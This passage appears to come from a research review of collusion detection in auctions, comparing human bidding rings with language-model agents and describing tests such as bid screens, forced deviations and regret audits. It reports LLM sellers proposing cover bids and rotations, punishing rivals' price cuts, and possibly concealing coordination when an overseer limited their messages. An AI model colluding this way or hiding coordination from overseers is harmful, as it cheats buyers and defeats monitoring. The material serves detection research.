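Human rings have dealt with outsiders in different ways. Caoui cites research on a Montreal asphalt cartel that kept rivals out by intimidation and a German cement cartel that shared its profit with importers. In *Commonwealth Edison Co. v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (N.D. Ill., 1965), a case that followed the electrical conspiracy, the manufacturer I-T-E alleged that larger companies had used economic pressure to make it take part. Outsiders may also benefit from a ring, as the Texas dairy did. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove in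 *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* that a ring can leave both members and outsiders better off at the auctioneer's expense.

The closest test with language models, in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, mixed two kinds of seller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to lower their prices to make a sale. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers earned $638, compared with $603 for an all-GPT-4.1 group and $536 for an all-Claude group, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking may be due to chance. Because the Claude sellers could also read and send messages, they were less cooperative members of the group rather than outsiders.

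The cover bids that language models have proposed, such as an ask of $71 to let GPT-4o win at $70, closely resemble those of the electrical manufacturers. But that proposal was for a double auction, and no language-model experiment has measured whether sellers keep such a promise in a tender for a single contract, where the higher quote would certainly lose.

Language models could leave a better record than human conspirators do. Investigators of the stamp ring had faxes and notes because one dealer was worried about being paid, and the electrical case depended heavily on testimony. The operator of a language-model bidder automatically has the notes it carries from one auction to the next, although a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it made its decisions.

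Both people and language models may hide collusion when someone is watching. Kawai and Nakabayashi ran a field experiment in which firms changed their bids after an intervention, and the findings suggest that the firms kept colluding and were concealing the evidence. Some language-model sellers switched to single symbols after an overseer limited their messages to five characters. This is weaker evidence of concealment, because the limit left them little room to write anything else.

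### Learned conduct or similar prices

Language models may be reproducing cartel conduct learned from text. Their training data probably includes news reports, court opinions and textbooks about bid rigging, and some models proposed rotations and narrowly losing bids within a few rounds. A Q-learning program, by contrast, needs thousands of auctions to find a profitable pattern and cannot propose anything. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* predicted that capable models would treat a chat channel between sellers as an implicit nudge to collude, even though the prompt didn't suggest collusion.

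Some of the sellers' behavior also looks more like a familiar account of a cartel than an effective way to make a profit. They tried to coordinate even though they knew which round was the last, and they earned less on average when they could talk. A model might do both because it was imitating a cartel, or because it was trying to maximize profit and misjudged how buyers would react.

A plan that resembles a human cartel's does not prove that the model copied it. People have invented such schemes many times, and Asker traces the earliest recorded knockout of this kind to a book sale in 1830. A model that reasons well could work out that two sellers gain by taking turns. Researchers could test this by keeping the same payoffs but removing every reference to auctions, sellers and prices. If the model then proposed such plans much less often, it was probably relying on what it had read about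 markets.

The opposing view, that language models resemble cartels only in their results, better fits the auctions in which bidders could not communicate. GPT-4's bids were well below the competitive level, but the published results contain no evidence of a designated winner, a side payment or a punishment. Q-learning programs, which are not trained on text, have reached even lower bids, so low bids do not require knowledge of cartels.

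*Non-Cooperative Tacit Collusion, Complementary Bidding and Incumbency Premium* interprets bids in the Dallas–Fort Worth milk auctions, including apparent cover bids, as largely consistent with firms acting in their own interest in a repeated game. It suggests that such evidence might be convincing enough to make proof of communication unnecessary. However, the ring's members had pleaded guilty to an agreement. If economists can explain a convicted cartel's bids without assuming an agreement, a similar pattern in a language model's bids is weak evidence that the model has learned to run a cartel.

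The chat experiments give the first view some support because the models proposed recognizable cartel methods as well as high prices. For silent bidding, the evidence so far suggests only that prices resemble those of human cartels.

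## Tests that separate collusion from other causes

Investigators who suspect a human bidding ring often have only the bids and the results. They use screens, which are statistical tests for patterns that competition would rarely produce. Researchers can do more with language-model bidders, because they can stop a session, copy it and run it twice from the same point.

The CMA's *Rigged bids real costs* explains that competition agencies until recently relied mostly on whistleblowers, complaints and ring members seeking leniency, but can now search procurement data themselves. Halvorson's November 2026 guide for US officials sorts the evidence into three layers: the pattern of bid prices; how suppliers win, lose or stay away over time; and which firms keep bidding together. It finds that scattered data and unclear responsibility hold agencies back more than technology does.

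Chassang and Kawai (2025) note in *Collusion in Public Procurement* that suspicious bids alone often don't give US authorities grounds for legal action. The OECD says that no single screen can catch every scheme. Many screens look for bids that a well-informed, profit-seeking firm would not make, but a language model may make such bids out of habit or by mistake.

### Bids that are too close together or too far apart

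A low-variance screen measures the spread of bids in an auction by dividing their standard deviation by their average. For the three cleaning firms that quoted $40, $60 and $80, the result is 33%. If a ring arranged quotes of $60, $62 and $64, the result would be 3%. Unusually similar bids in many auctions are a reason to investigate.

A screen based on the spread between bids would work badly on language models. If two bidders both know that a slot is worth $10 to each of them, competition leads both to bid $10, so the spread is zero. The spread is also zero if they collude and both bid $6. Two copies of the same model may also bid almost alike because they have the same instructions.

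*Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) presents a machine-learning method that combines several statistics on offer prices. Proz and Huber tested it on two Italian cases, one of which was a rotation scheme. The method classified up to about 95% of tenders correctly when the data covered only the suspected firms, and 98% when the data included other suppliers.

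Half the tenders in their data were collusive by design, and such accuracy is less useful when collusion is rare. If a ring has rigged one tender in 20 and the method classifies 95% of both rigged and honest tenders correctly, half its alarms are false. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, analyze an auction that offers suspected colluders only what the other bidders leave. They find that false alarms do more damage in this auction than missed colluders do.

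Other screens use the gap between winning and losing bids. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) examines about 7,000 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. Losing bids just above the winning bid were rare. Winners could therefore have asked for slightly more and still won, and competitive firms should not keep missing that opportunity. A ring may want the gap because it protects the designated winner. The Japanese competition authority investigated rings in four industries, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began.

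Rounding can also produce a gap. If every supplier quotes in whole thousands of dollars, no losing quote can be $500 above the winning one. Chassang and colleagues checked for this by removing the winning bid from each auction and comparing the bids that remained. Close bids were common among them, so rounding was not the cause. Screening language models requires a similar check. In the two GPT-4 auctions that Fish and colleagues published in detail, every bid was a multiple of ten cents, but the check can't be used on them because it needs at least three bidders and they had only two.

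Two models that tie at $6 would pass a screen for missing close bids, because a tie leaves no gap. They would be more likely to fail another test by Chassang and colleagues, which calculates how much more often a slightly better bid would have won. In the Japanese data, a price 2% lower would have more than quadrupled a firm's chance of winning. Bidding one cent more would double either model's wins at almost no cost. However, a bidder that had never tried the higher bid would also fail, and Chassang and colleagues stress that failing their tests does not necessarily mean collusion.

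Chassang and Kawai describe a test based on the order of the bids. In some Japanese auctions, the buyer kept its maximum price secret and asked for new bids if none met it. The lowest bidder in the first round stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest bids had almost tied. But the second- and third-lowest bidders changed places about half the time when their bids were close. This suggests that the firms had already chosen the winner and that the others were not trying to win.

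Researchers could ask language models to bid again. If each model cut its first quote by 5%, the same model would win again without any agreement. But the losers would also keep their order, so comparing their order in the two rounds would reveal the uniform cut.

### Bids that move together

Another screen predicts each firm's bid from its likely costs and checks whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids move together. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applies tests developed by the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye to highway projects in California.

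Competitive bids can also move together if the prediction leaves out an important cost, such as the local price of asphalt. It can be hard to know which costs to include. In the California data, the correlation between a firm's bid and its distance from the project was only 0.012, so other factors probably mattered more.

A researcher who writes the prompts knows all the information language-model bidders receive, so their bids are easier to predict. Agents running on the same model may still bid alike without any contact, though Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between sharing a model and bidding alike. A fair test would compare two bidders that have met repeatedly with two copies of the same models that have not. Only the amount by which the first pair's bids are more correlated than the second pair's could come from shared history.

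### Bidders who barely won or barely lost

Competition can also produce alternating winners. A construction firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to take on another cheaply, so a different firm wins next time.

Firms can take turns winning without colluding if busy firms have higher costs and so lose most auctions. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) separates this pattern from collusive rotation by comparing firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. When two competing firms' bids are almost equal, tiny differences that neither could foresee decide the winner, so each should win about half the time. If the less busy firm keeps winning even these close auctions, the difference in costs can't explain it.

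Kawai and colleagues first tried the test on Ohio school milk auctions from the 1980s, in which a ring of dairies had agreed not to underbid a school district's existing supplier. Existing suppliers won 86% of the auctions they entered against only ring members, excluding two years when the ring broke down. They won a similar share, 81%, of auctions without ring members. But among close bids, winners in the ring's auctions were 38 percentage points more likely than losers to be the existing supplier. In the other auctions, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance.

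The researchers then tested for rotation in about 11,000 municipal auctions in Japan. Firms that barely lost had won more work in the previous 90 days than firms that barely won. This difference was clear among high bids but not among low ones, as expected if collusion raises prices. But in both groups, firms that barely won were more likely to be the existing supplier than firms that barely lost, so the low bids may not all have been competitive.

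On language-model bids, this test could miss collusion or raise a false alarm:

- Two models that share a low price would pass, because a coin toss decides every tie and makes winners and losers alike.
- Two models that raise their bids by $1 after a loss and lower them by $1 after a win can fail, because the one that lost last time may always win narrowly.
- Competitive bidders can fail if they know each other's costs and bidding is free, as Kawai and colleagues acknowledge. If two suppliers know that their costs are $40 and $60, the cheaper one can quote just under $60 and narrowly beat the other every time.

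An experimenter can avoid the last problem by giving each bidder a new private cost in every auction and charging a small fee per bid. But neither the test nor a count of how often the winner changes would separate rotation from habit.

### Forcing one agent to deviate

To find out whether a threat is holding prices in place, a researcher has to see what happens when somebody breaks the pattern. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed such a test for language models that set prices or trade an asset. Their pricing test works as follows:

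1. The researchers save a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and all the random numbers for later periods.
2. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10% for one period. The model still writes its notes, but the program replaces its price.
3. Both versions continue, and the researchers compare the other firm's prices in the two.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the program cuts one firm's price to 1.63. If the other firm charges 1.63 in the next period, but stays at 1.81 in the run without the forced cut, it has matched the whole cut.

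Even a firm that cares only about its current profit would match part of a rival's price cut, because the cut lowers the firm's own most profitable price. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would match 29% to 44% of the cut, depending on prices and the cut's size. They count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that firm's would be and the cut doesn't pay. The table gives the results for four agents, each paired with a copy of itself. Gains and losses are in units of one period's competitive profit.

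| Pricing agent | Share of a 10% cut matched | Effect on the firm that cut |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0% | Gained 0.39 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often undercut it | 100% | Lost 0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted only | 23% | No clear gain or loss |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 101% | No clear gain or loss |

The two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, charged almost the same high price and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could have told them apart by price or profit. But one version ignored price cuts, so a rival would have gained by undercutting it, while the other matched them, so a rival would have lost by doing the same.

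This enforcement was fragile. The table shows the first of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and only four of the nine produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other firm matched them.

Of the nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. A model can therefore retaliate without sustaining a successful cartel. None of the trading agents punished unless the researchers told them to.

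Written threats were a poor predictor of what the models did. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate.

The results also weaken some earlier evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to charge less after its rival charged less. Tran and Yu found the same tendency in gpt-oss-20b when only the current period's profit counted, so it had no reason to punish.

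Comparing copies works best when the researcher controls the computers that run the model. Two unforced copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls on Tran and Yu's own machines, but in only 23% to 45% through OpenAI's service. The lower agreement makes small responses harder to detect.

### Implanting reasons in an agent's notes

A forced price cut shows how a rival reacts, but not whether an agent keeps its price high to avoid that reaction. To test this, Fish and colleagues changed the notes that their GPT-4 pricing agents carried from one period to the next. They reset sessions to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and compared its next price with the original one.

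Across 3,024 such tests, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. In another 4,032 tests, the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor, and prices fell by an average of 0.038. In both experiments they also erased the agent's file of insights, which could itself have affected prices. But prices moved in opposite directions after the same erasure, so the content of the sentences probably mattered.

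The result shows that a written fear of price wars can raise prices, but not how much of the original high price came from that fear. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The effect was larger under the prompt that had produced lower prices (0.058 compared with 0.020). Fish and colleagues suggest that agents given the higher-price prompt were already avoiding price wars, even when their notes did not mention price wars.

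The GPT-4 bidders kept the same kind of notes, so the method could work in auctions. A researcher could replace a low bidder's plan with a statement that its rival never reacts to higher bids. If the bidder then raised its bid, the expected reaction had probably kept its earlier bids low.

### A forced bid in an auction

These experiments concern pricing or trading, not auctions. A forced-deviation test could also work in an auction, but it would need a different standard for what counts as punishment.

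Suppose an item is worth v to each of two bidders, and both have settled on bidding 0.4v. The winner makes 0.6v, so each earns 0.3v per round on average. The researcher copies the session and forces the first bidder to bid slightly more than 0.4v once. That bidder wins and makes almost 0.6v, about 0.3v more than its average. In each later round that the rival responds by bidding v, the first bidder earns nothing, which is 0.3v less than its average.

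The table shows the overall effect on the first bidder if it goes back to 0.4v immediately after the forced bid.

| Rival's response | Effect on first bidder | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.4v | Gains 0.3v | No punishment |
| Bids slightly more than the forced bid once, then 0.4v | Breaks even | Probably adjustment |
| Bids v once, then 0.4v | Breaks even | Possible retaliation, but too short to deter |
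| Bids v twice, then 0.4v | Loses 0.3v | Consistent with punishment |
| Bids v from then on | Loses 0.3v more each round after the first | Lasting punishment or a return to competition |

In the pricing game, matching a price cut in full goes further than maximizing current profit would require. In a first-price auction, however, the most profitable reply to a known bid is to outbid it by the smallest possible step, so a rival that matches or slightly exceeds the forced bid may only be trying to win the next auction. Bidding v is better evidence of punishment, because the rival gives up the profit it could have made by bidding just above the forced bid. The evidence is stronger still if the rival later returns to 0.4v.

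The first bidder's losses alone do not show that its rival is punishing it. A rival pursuing only its own profit could keep bidding slightly above 0.4v, and the first bidder would then lose every auction until it raised its bid.

A model may also raise its bid after any loss. To check this, the researcher can make another copy in which both bidders stay at 0.4v and the rival loses the coin toss. If the rival raises its bid just as much in this copy, it is reacting to the loss rather than the higher bid.

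Breaking ties by coin toss also makes actual profits a noisy measure. Over five tied auctions, a bidder's total profit has a standard deviation of about 0.67v, more than twice the gain from outbidding. Counting each tie as half a win for each bidder removes much of this noise.

### Regret audits

In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed auditing algorithms by measuring their regret. A bidder's regret is the extra profit it would have made by changing its bids in some consistent way, assuming its rivals' bids had stayed the same. If two bidders tie at 0.4v in every auction, either could have nearly doubled its profit by always bidding slightly more, so each has a regret of about 0.3v per auction. If both bid v, neither has any regret.

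To calculate a bidder's regret, an auditor needs to know what the item is worth to the bidder. This is usually hard to find out for a human firm, but it may be in a language model's prompt. However, the auditor can't tell from high regret alone why the bidder passed up a better bid. A bidder that fears retaliation has the same regret as one that never noticed the better bid, because the calculation ignores how the rival would have reacted.

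Colluding bidders can also have no regret. If two firms in a second-price auction for the $10 slot take turns bidding $10 and zero, the seller receives nothing. Both firms would still pass a regret audit, because neither could profit by bidding more out of turn.

### Using several criteria together

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, combine three criteria for tacit collusion. They simulated markets in which four power producers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to choose their bids. None of the producers used a language model. The criteria were:

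- Punishment: when one producer begins to maximize its immediate profit, the others lower their prices for a while and then return to their old bids.
- Dependence on foresight: collusion weakens if the programs have little memory and give almost no weight to future profit.
- A short-run gain from deviating: a producer can earn more by changing its bids, but profits fall below their original level once the others respond in their own interest.

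The researchers trained the programs in 18 simulated markets and selected three suspicious cases for closer testing. They judged that two met all three criteria. The third met none of the criteria, although its prices were also above the competitive level. Those prices more plausibly came from the limited capacity of power lines, which protected some producers from competition.

The evidence for the foresight criterion is mixed. The researchers expected that shortening the programs' memory and reducing the weight on future profit would lower prices, but bids did not consistently fall. They still counted the criterion as met in two cases because the punishment disappeared. This suggests that the punishment depended on memory or foresight but that much of the high price did not depend on the punishment.

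Researchers can test a language model's foresight without retraining it by telling it that the next auction is the last. Erasing its history would be less informative because that would also remove information about how strongly its rival competes. In the forced-bid experiment, the researcher would give this notice in both the forced and unforced copies, just after the forced bid. If the rival still bid higher in the forced copy, it would probably be adjusting to stronger competition, since there would be no later auctions for a threat to influence.
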